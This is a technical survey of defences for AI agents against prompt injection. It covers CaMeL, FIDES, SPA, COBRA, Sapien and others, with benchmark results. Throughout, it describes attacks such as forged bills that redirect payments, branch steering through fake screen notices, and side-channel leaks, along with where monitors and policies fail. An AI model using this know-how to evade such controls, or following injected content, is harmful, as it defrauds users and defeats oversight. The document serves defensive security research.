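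Suppose the booking agent chooses from a shortlist of eight properties for a five-night stay. Seven cost $100 a night, and the eighth, which belongs to the attacker, costs $900. A hostile email can select the eighth with only three bits, and the user then pays $4,500 instead of $500. Removing that property narrows the channel only from 3 bits to 2.8, but it reduces the possible overpayment from $4,000 to zero.

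The listing number in the booking script is a worse case. It is a whole number, so Jacob and colleagues' rules allow it, and 20 bits are enough to identify the attacker's property among a million. Typed outputs would stop the attacker from using the email to give the agent a new task, but the attacker could still choose who gets the money.

Some systems let developers write rules that depend on the type of a value. In FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a policy may let a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted text influence a consequential action, on the grounds that the attacker controls only one bit. This is reasonable if both answers lead to acceptable outcomes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents as programs, has an operation called *endorse* that lets a plan declare untrusted data fit for trusted use. Its security theorem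 holds without exception only for plans that never use this operation, and both successful attacks in its tests relied on endorsed data.

Small answers can also leak secrets. A six-digit security code contains just under 20 bits, so 20 yes-or-no answers could reveal it to an attacker who controls the questions and can see what the agent does in response. FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover what an observer infers from the order of the agent's tool calls. The system's designers judged that preventing this would make agents too restricted to be useful.

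*SPA* (2026) summarises classical integrity rules, which would bar untrusted data from the booking if the tool required trusted inputs. Bob's recommendation therefore needs an exception, as does the account number on an honest bill. The developer could accept only properties that the user has already saved and that cost less than a set amount, but this would exclude properties the user has never heard of, which recommendations are usually meant to introduce.

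The user has to confirm a booking at a new property. The confirmation page should take the address, total price and cancellation terms from the booking site rather than from a summary by the model, which a hostile email can influence. Willison warns that people who have to approve everything soon click "OK" without reading. But one confirmation per booking is probably bearable, and a user who is unsure can ask Bob.

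## CaMeL, which writes its plan before reading untrusted content

CaMeL is a code-then-execute system that also tracks where each value in its program came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The tracking is a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data by source and secrecy, keeps the labels attached as programs use the data, and checks them before taking an action.

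### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL has two models, as in the dual LLM design, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. A request goes through these steps, as *SPA* describes them:

1. The planner, a model that has read the user's request but no emails, web pages or files, writes a program.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls it contains.
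3. When the program needs a fact from free text, such as the amount on a bill, the interpreter gives the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, called a capability, which lists where the value came from and who may receive it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against a policy for that tool.

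If a call breaks the policy, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it. The planner never sees the values that the program produces. The program can still contain branches and loops, so its actions may depend on an email's contents, but only in ways the planner specified beforehand.

The records have to survive when the program combines values. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* gives the usual rule. If z is computed from x and y, then

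sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

For example, if Ann and Ben may read one file and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read text made from both. The same rule applies to a model's answers, because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input influenced them. A summary of a stranger's email therefore counts as coming from the stranger, even if it looks harmless.

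### Paying a forged bill

Suppose a user writes, "Pay this month's bill from Northside Electric. It came by email." The planner writes a program with three steps:

1. Search the inbox for this month's bill from Northside Electric and store it as `mail`.
2. Ask the second model for the account number and the amount in `mail`, and store them as `account` and `amount`.
3. Call `send_money(account, amount)`.

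The real bill is for $84. An attacker sends a convincing copy with a different account number and an amount of $840, and the search returns the copy.

Without labels, the program sends $840 to the attacker. The second model reads both values correctly, and the forged bill contains no instructions to the model. The program runs the steps the planner intended, in the right order.

With labels, `account` and `amount` are both marked as coming from the email's sender. Suppose the policy for `send_money` requires the account number to come from the user or the user's list of saved payees, and lets an email set the amount only up to $150. The account number fails because it came from the email, and the amount fails because it is over $150, so the interpreter stops before the payment.

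It would also block a genuine bill, because that account number comes from an email too. The labels, which only record where a number came from, can't show whether it is the right one. A better program would look up Northside Electric among the saved payees and take only the amount from the email. The genuine $84 payment would then go through. An attacker could still forge a bill for $150, but the extra $66 would go to the electricity company, which could refund it.

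The fixed program and the labels therefore protect against different things:

| What the attacker tries | Fixed program alone | With labels and this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Add a second transfer | Blocked | Blocked |
| Put in their own account number | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Raise the amount | Succeeds | Limited to $150 |
| Get private data into the payment's reference line | Succeeds if the program copies such data there | Blocked if the payee may not read it |
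| Give the user false information about the bill | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The first row depends on the program having a single transfer and no loop. If the user had asked the agent to pay every bill in the inbox, the program would loop over the emails, and the attacker could cause more transfers by sending more bills. The program would still be fixed, but only the policy could stop the extra payments.

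Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing two of their four properties: that actions trace back to the user's instructions, and that data goes only where it should. They give it no credit for containing malicious tools, or for protecting the model's judgment, as the last row of the table suggests. Even the two full ratings assume good policies, because, as *SPA* points out, CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone having written a correct and complete policy for each tool. A developer who forgets to write one for `send_money` gets only the protection in the table's middle column.

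### Side channels

The policies check what goes into each tool call, but an outsider may also learn something from whether a call happens. Narisetty and colleagues report that the CaMeL paper demonstrates two such leaks in its own system and concludes that the system "is vulnerable to side-channel attacks".

One leak comes from indirect dependencies. Suppose a program fetches a public web page only if the user's bank balance is above $10,000. The page's address is not secret, so the call can pass the policy. But the website's owner can see whether the request arrives, and so learns something about the balance. A loop could leak more. If it fetched the page once for every thousand dollars, the number of visits would reveal the balance to within a thousand dollars. An attacker can't write such a program, though, and would have to wait for a user whose request led to one.

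The other leak uses exceptions, which are errors that stop a program. Suppose the second model reads a private file together with the attacker's email, and the program later fetches a page from the attacker's website. Text in the email could make the model return an answer in the wrong format if the file contains a certain word. The program would then stop before fetching the page, and the attacker could infer from the missing visit that the word is there. This seems more dangerous than the first leak because the attacker chooses what to find out about the file.

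The CaMeL paper also discusses a timing channel, which its implementation mitigates. If the time between two visible actions depends on private data, someone who measures the delay can learn about that data.

The strictest remedy is noninterference, which requires that changing the secret data not change anything an outsider can observe. The FIDES paper calls this too restrictive, because it would effectively ban any publicly visible tool call after the agent reads secret data.

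### AgentDojo and harder tests

CaMeL's best-known results come from AgentDojo with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a 10-cent request would cost about 28 cents. The attacks were AgentDojo's fixed set, written before CaMeL existed.

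*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL and nine other defences against attacks that change in response to failure. The attack software had six rounds to revise each injection, using only the success rates of earlier versions. Across five models, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of them it caused the largest drop in the number of ordinary tasks completed.

The security result is encouraging but not very surprising. CaMeL's labels do not depend on how an injection is worded, so rewording it should not help, and the simulated attacker did not know which defence it faced. A harder test would use an attacker who has read the policies and looks for harmful values they allow, or who tries the side channels.

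The drop in usefulness may be partly because most of the models were small, fast ones. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models handle hidden values and labels better.

CaMeL did far worse on *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the newer benchmark in which plans have to change midway. All 60 tasks require such a change and include at least one helpful third-party instruction. They cover online shopping, software projects and everyday errands. For instance, a checkout page might include an instruction to log in first, and the login might require a code sent by email. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

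| Share of AgentDyn tasks completed, no attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53% | 52% | 60% | 10% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but this is weak evidence of its security because the agent completed no tasks. Li and colleagues attribute that failure to the fixed program. They also count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan, which helps explain why CaMeL did so well there.

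The zeros are not an estimate of how CaMeL would perform in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a fixed program handles badly. They also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the test does not show what CaMeL could do with a person available to help. The case for CaMeL depends heavily on how many real requests resemble AgentDyn's tasks, which is not yet known.

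DRIFT, another system in the same test, also starts with a plan but lets a model approve changes to it. With GPT-4o, it completed 30% of the tasks, and attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. However, an attacker can try to manipulate the model into approving a change. Ma and colleagues' revised attacks raised the attack success rate against DRIFT on AgentDojo from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini.

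### When the email decides what happens next

Ma and colleagues sort AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content:

- In a fully specified task, the request contains everything, as when a user asks to change their address and gives the new one.
- In a task with open parameters, the user names the action but the details are elsewhere, such as in a file containing a bill.
- In a task with an open action, the content decides what to do. Their example is a request to carry out everything on a to-do list at a web address.

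With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases that left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. The tasks that most need protection are also the ones a fixed plan handles worst, because CaMeL's planner cannot write the calls for a to-do list it has not seen. It could write a branch for each kind of chore it expects, but the list's author would then control which branch runs.

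"Pay the bill in the email" usually belongs to the second group, and the forged bill shows why that group is difficult. The task can move into the third group if the email says that the invoice is on the supplier's website or that the supplier has moved to a new payment service. An agent that follows these directions lets the email determine its next step, but one that ignores them may be unable to pay a real bill.

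Gong and Deng (2026) encountered the same problem with a different design in *PlanGuard*. The agent can read any content and proposes actions as usual. A separate planner, which sees only the user's request, lists the actions the request should need. Code approves any action that exactly matches one on the list and blocks any tool that isn't on it. If the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

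They tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases, using an agent told to obey commands in tool results. PlanGuard cut the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the judging model cut these rates to about 1% and 3%.

InjecAgent has 17 tools for the user's tasks and 62 for the attacker's goals, so its attacks probably almost always call a tool the user's task doesn't need. A forged account number in a payment the user requested is much harder to catch. Gong and Deng acknowledge this, using "Pay the bill in the email" as their example. The isolated planner has the user's request to pay, but no account number to compare with the agent's. The judging model doesn't have one either, and it also reads the agent's reasoning, which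 the attacker's text may have influenced.

Gong and Deng plan to address the gap by extracting the details with fixed rules. This would prevent a model from altering the account number, but the rules would still extract the attacker's number from a forged bill.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, keeps the labels but drops the fixed program. Its planner chooses each tool call after the previous one returns. The software keeps a label covering everything the planner has read. If a new result is less trusted or more secret than that label, the software stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

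The planner can then do one of three things:

- pass the variable to a tool without reading it
- have an isolated model answer a question about it, with the answer going into another variable
- inspect it, which puts the full text into the planner's own input

Once the planner reads untrusted text, its whole input becomes untrusted. The policy then blocks any consequential action the planner proposes, because the attacker may have suggested it.

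Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner has the isolated model write the summary, then sends the variable containing it without reading the contents. The colleague's name is trusted because it comes from the user's request, and the policy can allow an untrusted message to a trusted recipient. An injection in one of the emails could distort the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

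FIDES can also handle some tasks that a program written in advance cannot. If Bob's hotel recommendation is in a document linked from his email, the planner can read the email, find the link and open the document, provided the policy treats opening documents as harmless. It could then tell the user which hotel Bob recommends, but it could not book the hotel without approval, because it has read untrusted text. FIDES has the same problem as CaMeL with Northside Electric's bill, since the account number still comes from an email.

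With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, practical attacks worked against every planner tested, including FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, than a basic agent using the same model and the same kind of enforcement. Most of this advantage came from avoiding needless contact with untrusted text.

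### Asking the user less often

An agent that stops and asks for approval can complete more tasks, at the price of interrupting the user. Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons such as 77% against 84% are unfair for this reason. The defended agent has to manage without any approvals, while the undefended one acts freely, although many real products would make it ask before each consequential action. They propose measuring

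TCR@k = the share of tasks completed with at most k approvals

where TCR stands for task completion rate. TCR@0 covers only the tasks that an agent can finish safely on its own.

They also built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES. In earlier designs, the planner encounters a policy only when the software blocks a call. Prudentia's planner reads each tool's policy in advance and has to justify any decision to inspect untrusted text. In the Northside Electric example, a planner given the rule about account numbers could look up the company among the saved payees from the start.

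The results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged over five runs, were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| The same agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and FIDES needed 36.8, though FIDES completed slightly more tasks when approvals were unlimited (75.7% against 73.2%).

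Some of the saving comes from letting the user endorse a piece of untrusted data, which the software then treats as trusted, instead of approving each action. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list, where endorsing the email interrupts the user once instead of ten times.

This is convenient, but it relies heavily on a single decision. If an attacker has slipped an eleventh item into the list, a user who approves each action will be asked about it separately, while a user who skims the email and endorses it may never notice. The experiments don't show how serious this is, because they counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed the user would always answer correctly.

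Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that browse simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Depending on the model, attacks diverted a basic agent in 15% to 29% of cases on GitLab and 36% to 61% on Reddit. No attack worked against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the user only asked the agents to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agents never had to find out from the page what to do next.

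### SPA and agents with a memory

Many assistants keep information from one request to the next, so an injection read during one request can affect a later one. In the example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and remember the details. The invoice contains an attacker's account number and an instruction aimed at the model. On Tuesday the user says, "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday." If the planner reads the stored invoice to find out what the user means, it also reads the instruction, and even if the planner doesn't read the invoice, the attacker's account number can still end up in the payment.

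SPA goes back to writing the whole plan in advance. It stores each result's value, label and description separately. The planner wrote the description on Monday, before any tool ran, so it contains nothing from the invoice. On Tuesday the new planner sees only that an Acme invoice exists and what form it takes. SPA loads the invoice itself only while the plan is running, with Monday's label still attached.

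SPA also checks the labels before it runs anything. The planner has to write its plan in a small language with six kinds of step: fetch a stored result, call a tool, question an isolated model, show something to the user, branch and loop. The planner can't do arithmetic or define functions in this language, so a checker can follow every label through the plan. If a tool call would break a policy, SPA rejects the whole plan. It doesn't let the planner try again, because a planner that kept revising might eventually find an unsafe plan that passed. If a step would show the user something that the policy forbids, SPA hides only that item.

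The checker also labels the conditions under which a step runs. If a plan pays a bill only when an email says it is urgent, the payment counts as influenced by the email even if the account number and amount are trusted. The same rule would catch the program that fetched a web page depending on the user's bank balance, since the fetch would be labeled as secret as the balance. The rule probably would not remove the exception leak, because SPA stops partway through a plan if a tool fails or a value has the wrong format, and an outsider might notice which steps never ran.

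Girrens and Wang, who built SPA, tested it on AgentDojo and on a version they adapted so that later requests depend on earlier ones:

| | AgentDojo | Version with linked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, label checks off | 53.0% | 62.5% |
| Tasks completed, label checks on | 29.0% | 35.3% |
| Attack success, label checks on | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The memory worked well. When a later request needed a stored result, the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the checks on and 95.4% with them off. But the checks stopped SPA from completing nearly half of the tasks it otherwise could, mainly because they reject plans in which outside information leads to a consequential action, such as paying a legitimate bill.

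Telling SPA's planner the policies in advance, as Prudentia does, might recover some of these tasks. The policies come from the developer, so reading them would not expose the planner to an attacker. Knowing the policies would help when the user already has a trusted record of the payee. For a first payment to a supplier, the account number may exist only on the invoice, and someone would have to confirm it with the supplier through a separate channel.

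## Fixed plans for agents that operate a screen

CaMeL writes its plan before reading untrusted content, and the plan uses named tools. Its planner can write `send_money(account, amount)` in advance because that call does the same thing every time. Many programs offer no such tools, so an agent has to look at the screen, click and type as a person would. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planner that never sees the screen can still write a workable plan for this kind of agent.

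### Why the agent seems to need constant sight

A click specifies only a pair of coordinates, so the same click might log the user in, delete a file or open an advertisement, depending on what is at that point on the screen. The agent cannot know where a button is until it sees the button, and each click may change the screen in ways that are hard to foresee.

Even the starting screen is uncertain. If a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the browser may be closed, open on an empty tab or already showing a weather site, and a cookie notice may cover the page. Ordinary screen agents handle this by taking a new screenshot after every action and giving it to the model that chooses the next action. Any advertisement or comment on the page therefore reaches that model just before it decides what to do.

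Hiding the screen from the planner removes this danger, and Foerster and colleagues argue that the planner can still plan without seeing it, as long as it can list the screens likely to appear. The planner writes a program with a branch for each one, and a separate perception model reads the screen while the program runs. They call this single-shot planning because the planner writes the whole program at once and cannot revise it.

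### Observe, verify, act

The planner's standing instructions tell it to build the program from a repeated pattern:

1. **Observe.** The perception model describes the screen, or the program reads the text of the page.
2. **Verify.** A function called `verify_hypothesis` gives that description to an isolated model, along with a condition the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The answer is OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.
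3. **Act.** The perception model looks for an item the planner has described, such as the site's own search box, and returns its coordinates. The program then clicks there or types.

One task in the tests was "Browse the natural products database." The plan that OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote for it first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty browser tab, and has a branch for each. It tries four descriptions of the button that accepts cookies. It looks for a search box on the site, falls back on a general web search, and scrolls down up to three times if it finds no link for browsing. The task actually starts on drugs.com, where the database is several clicks away. A weaker plan by Google's Gemini 3 Pro has fewer branches and leaves the site too soon in search of another database.

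Plans like these are much larger than the ones CaMeL writes for AgentDojo:

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks, generic instructions | Screen tasks, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

About half of the steps in a screen plan are fallbacks that a given run never reaches, but they are worth having. The agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts when the planner followed the pattern, compared with 11 when the planner had only generic instructions.

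The extra branches also matter for security. In AgentDojo, 79% of branches depend only on values inside the plan, such as a loop counter, compared with 9% in the observe-verify-act plans. About 24 of the 40 branches in an average screen plan depend on a model's reading of the screen, and a false answer at any of these can change which steps the plan runs.

### How useful the agent remains

Foerster and colleagues tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. The benchmark cannot score 30 of these automatically and counts them as successes by default, which leaves 339 that it can score.

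The paper's headline result is that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 tasks that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence in one attempt of at most 15 steps. With a fixed plan and Claude as the perception model, the agent solved 62 of these tasks (56.9%) in at least one of five attempts, and 31 (28.4%) on the first attempt.

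The 57% figure therefore compares five attempts with one, and it applies only if someone can tell which of the five worked. Repeated attempts are also less useful when actions have consequences. If an agent emails the wrong person, the user cannot undo that by choosing a later attempt.

However, the choice of tasks favours the undefended agent. By construction it scores 100% on them, and anything the defended agent can do that Claude alone could not is left out. Results for UI-TARS, a small open model, suggest how much this matters:

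| UI-TARS, first attempt | Without the defence | With a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 tasks it had solved undefended | 60 | 25 |
| All 339 tasks | 60 | 51 |

The defended agent loses 15% of its ability over the whole benchmark, though it seems to lose more than half on the selected tasks. About half of its successes were on tasks that UI-TARS alone had failed. A frontier model would probably gain less from this setup, because GPT-5, a much stronger model, planned for UI-TARS. So 28.4% may be too pessimistic for Claude, but only a run on all 339 tasks would show by how much.

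The paper also claims an improvement of up to 19% for small models. That figure compares three attempts with the defence (29.0%) to one attempt without it (24.4%), and both percentages include the 30 default successes. When limited to one attempt either way, UI-TARS did slightly better without the defence.

The quality of the planner made a large difference. In a small test of nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 and the weakest planners solved 4. Changing the perception model made little difference, with three models solving 39, 40 and 41 of the same 60 tasks within five attempts. All of these models date from 2025, so current planners may well write better plans.

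Planning everything in advance was also fairly cheap. On those 17 tasks, the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version based on FIDES, which chooses one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many because it resends the whole history to the planner at every step. With up to five attempts per task, model fees came to $5.40 for the CaMeL version and $76.07 for the FIDES version.

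The FIDES version solved about as many tasks, but only after its builders let the planner read yes-or-no answers. FIDES normally hides every result from the planner, which would leave the planner unable to react to the screen. The builders limited how much information these answers revealed by capping the number of actions, the number of calls and how often the planner could query the same result.

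### Branch steering

In branch steering, the attacker makes the perception model misread the screen so that the program takes a branch that suits the attacker. The plan already permits that branch, so the attack adds no new action to the plan.

Suppose a user asks a screen agent to buy their usual kettle from an online shop or, if it is sold out, the alternative that the shop suggests, up to $60. The planner writes:

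1. Open the page for the usual kettle, which costs $35.
2. Ask the perception model whether the kettle is in stock.
3. If it is, click "Buy".
4. If it is sold out, open the suggested alternative, check that the price is no more than $60, and click "Buy".

Another seller pays the shop to show that seller's kettle as the suggested alternative. The seller also places an advertisement on the page with a picture that looks like a "sold out" notice. The perception model classifies the usual kettle as sold out, the interpreter goes to step 4, and the user pays $59 for the seller's kettle.

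Control-flow integrity holds here because the planner wrote every action and condition before any model saw the page, and the program followed them exactly. Data-flow integrity fails because the seller's picture determined which branch ran, and the user paid $24 more for a kettle they had not wanted. The forged "verified" in the refund agent worked the same way, but the shop could check its own records, while a screen agent can often check only what is on the screen.

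Foerster and colleagues left CaMeL's labels and policies out of the test. A policy can do little with `click`, which has no fixed meaning.

Control-flow integrity guarantees less for clicks than for named tools. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that fixing the program does not determine what a click on the screen will do. If the plan contains a click to close a notice and the perception model returns the coordinates of another button, the agent clicks that button while still following the plan.

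### Cross-checks and false alarms

Foerster and colleagues built two branch-steering attacks. One put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the routine for accepting cookies sent the agent to the attacker's website. The other altered an advertisement's pixels so that the perception model chose a different link from the one the plan described.

They also built two defences that use other models to check the perception model's answers. One compares each answer with the web page's code. The other has a second model, from a different company, examine the screenshot. Both attacks succeeded against these checks.

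The checks did catch some attempts, at the price of false alarms:

| | Check against the page's code | With the screenshot check added |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notices caught | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Honest tasks with a false alarm | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| Honest browser tasks with a false alarm | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Each check was tested on a different version of the fake notice, so the detection rates do not show which check is better. With ten runs each, the true rates could also be far from the measured ones. In almost all the false alarms, a checker flagged a genuine cookie notice as fake.

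On the first attempt, the combined check raised a false alarm in two of the eight browser tasks. At that rate, if one browser task in a hundred met an attack and the check caught half of them, only about one warning in fifty would be real, which would make the warnings hard to use. The checkers' instructions already concentrated on fake notices in advertisements. According to the paper, telling them to look for more kinds of attack would reduce usefulness much further.

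Some of the fake notices failed regardless of the checks, because the plan happened to search only for real buttons, which the attacker could not create in an ordinary advertisement. Narrower searches might therefore be a better defence than a check by another model, though nobody has yet tested them systematically.

### What the fixed plan still buys

Foerster and colleagues reply that the fixed plan remains valuable despite branch steering. An attacker cannot make the agent do something the planner did not write. A person or a program can inspect the plan before it runs, and other defences can build on it. Serious attacks also become harder, because several false readings have to agree:

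| Attacker's goal | What the plan must already contain | False readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agent to the attacker's site | A routine search, for example for a cookie notice | One |
| Make the task fail | Any search for an item on the screen | One |
| Redirect a payment | A payment, with the user logged in | At least two |
| Send out private data | A step that reads the data and a later one that sends it | At least two |
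| Add an action the plan lacks | Not possible | – |

The first of these points is the strongest, but as Piet and colleagues pointed out, a misdirected click may do something the planner never intended.

Inspecting a plan has practical limits. The average plan for a single request has 213 lines and 40 branches, and few users would read it. A program could check it for certain steps, but the plan identifies a click's target only by a description, so neither a user nor a program could determine from the plan what the click will hit.

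The argument about several readings holds for payments in which the agent must find both the recipient's field and the confirmation button. But the number of false readings an attack needs depends on the plan. In the kettle example one is enough, because the shop's own suggestion completes the attack. Two readings may also both be wrong if the attacker controls much of the page they rely on.

The instructions that make these plans work also help attackers. Nearly every browser plan handles cookie notices early and in much the same way, so an attacker can prepare for that step without knowing the user's task.

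### Limits attached to each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, measured branch steering on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 101 tasks, from bank transfers to changes in a patient's medication. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against an ordinary screen agent and 89.5% against one with a fixed plan. Control-flow integrity alone gave almost no protection against attacks designed to stay within the plan.

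In their defence, COBRA, the planner attaches limits to every branch before the run starts. The limits specify which websites the branch may contact and, where possible, which operations it may perform there and with what values. Software between the agent and the network then checks each outgoing request. It checks requests rather than clicks because a request to approve a loan includes the loan and the operation, which the click that caused it does not.

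No attack in the benchmark succeeded against COBRA, and the agent kept 97% of the usefulness of the plain fixed-plan version. However, an attack counted as a success only if the harmful action broke the limits in force at that moment. The result is therefore good evidence that the software enforces its limits, but weaker evidence that the planner always chooses the right ones. In the kettle example, a limit of $60 would block an order for $600 but not the one for $59, which the user had allowed.

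COBRA might not be able to enforce even the $60 limit. Many shops' checkout requests may contain only an item number. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA would then have to read the price from the screen, where it may be unable to tell the shop's price from one in an advertisement. COBRA also cannot judge the meaning of free text, such as whether a comment is offensive, and it does not cover applications that write directly to the user's files.

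The finer limits require an approved description of each site's operations, which few websites publish. When COBRA had such descriptions, it stopped all 19 attacks taken from WASP, the benchmark of simulated GitLab and Reddit pages. Without them, it could limit only which sites the agent contacted, and the 14 attacks that stayed on the same site succeeded.

The paper also gives a fairer estimate of how much a fixed plan reduces usefulness, because the agents with and without the defense both had five attempts at each of the 361 tasks. The tasks came from a version of OSWorld in which agents can use some named tools as well as the screen. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 51.0% of them undefended and 38.8% under COBRA, so it kept about three quarters of its performance. With GPT-5 planning and UI-TARS reading the screen, merging five plans into one program raised first-attempt successes from 78 tasks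 to 105.

### Replacing clicks with named operations

Piet and colleagues prefer that agents avoid the screen where possible. Websites already carry out operations such as searching a catalogue or adding an item to a basket, so developers could offer these to agents as named tools. A plan would then need no branches for cookie notices or missing buttons. Six annotators judged that plans for all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, could be written in advance if every site had a complete set of such tools. The researchers did not run an agent to confirm this. The existing interface of the benchmark's discussion forum covers only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks.

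In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, called Baya, after preparing the tools for each site by hand. Baya solved 77.8% of 581 tasks from a revised version of WebArena, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary browser agent. An ordinary agent that also had website tools solved 66.7%, so the tools probably account for about half of the gain. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 60 for the browser agent.

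None of the WASP attacks succeeded against Baya, while 25.5% succeeded against the browser agent. But Chow and colleagues exclude what they call outcome manipulation, in which an attacker changes the values a program uses or the branch it takes. Their example is a seller whose text tricks the agent into buying a counterfeit. Named tools would stop a planned click from landing on the wrong button, but the kettle seller could still succeed if the program relied on a model's reading of the seller's text or pictures.

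## Policies that check the sequence of tool calls

COBRA lets a screen agent act only within limits that software checks at every outgoing request. The same approach suits agents with named tools: the model chooses its own steps, and code checks each tool call against a policy before running it. Such a checker is a reference monitor, an idea that J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Narisetty and colleagues use his three requirements as a checklist for agents. A reference monitor must be:

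- always invoked, so that no action can go around it
- tamper-proof, so that an attacker cannot change it or its policy
- small enough to verify, so that people can examine all of it

Earlier sections described a failure of each kind. Claude Code's approval prompts did not cover the network command that leaked the secret keys. A check inside a LangGraph application gives no protection if an attacker can run code in the same process. ControlValve judges calls partly with a language model that is far too large for anyone to verify.

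### Getting work done and forbidding harm

When a run enters the Refund state of the refund agent's state machine, also called an automaton, the orchestrator sends the money. A policy automaton only checks the calls the agent proposes. If it has a transition for a call, it moves to a new state. Otherwise, the software refuses the call.

The two kinds of automaton fail in opposite ways. Let L be the set of call sequences, including arguments, that an automaton permits. Let G be the sequences that complete the user's task and H the harmful ones. To get work done, L must contain at least one sequence from G. To forbid harm,

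L ∩ H = ∅

A policy that refuses every call satisfies this condition but is useless. A policy also cannot make an agent complete its task. If injected text persuades the agent to give up, the agent proposes no forbidden call, so the monitor does not intervene.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example in which one small change makes a policy block a permitted action and allow a forbidden one. An agent may delete files A and B once each. For every deletion, the software looks through the permissions in order and uses up the first one that fits. The list starts with a permission for B, followed by one for A, so deleting A and then B works. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can delete A again but can't delete B.

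### How Sapien checks a sequence

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor from Google whose policies cover whole sequences of calls. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and the documentation of the tools, and nothing else. It then writes a policy as a pattern:

- `a . b` means a, then b
- `a + b` means one or the other
- `a*` means a any number of times
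- `a || b` means both, with their steps mixed in any order

A policy can also save the result of a call under a name and check later calls against that result. Suppose a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to permit `send_money` with any payee and amount. Sapien's policy can require the agent to fetch the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender and for an amount on that list.

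Software converts the pattern into an automaton that advances with each permitted call. Unlike CaMeL's program, which carries out the task, the policy only checks calls, so the agent can make any sequence of calls that the pattern allows.

One of the paper's examples has two jobs: forwarding an invoice from Acme to the accounting department, and replying to a question from Bob. In simplified form, the policy is

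`(search_emails@inv . forward_email) || (search_emails@bob . reply_email)`

where `inv` and `bob` are the names of the saved results. A short function checks that the forwarded message is an Acme invoice that the search saved as `inv` returned, and another check applies to the reply. The policy does not restrict the search terms. After the agent's first search, the software therefore cannot tell which job the search belongs to, and it keeps track of both possibilities.

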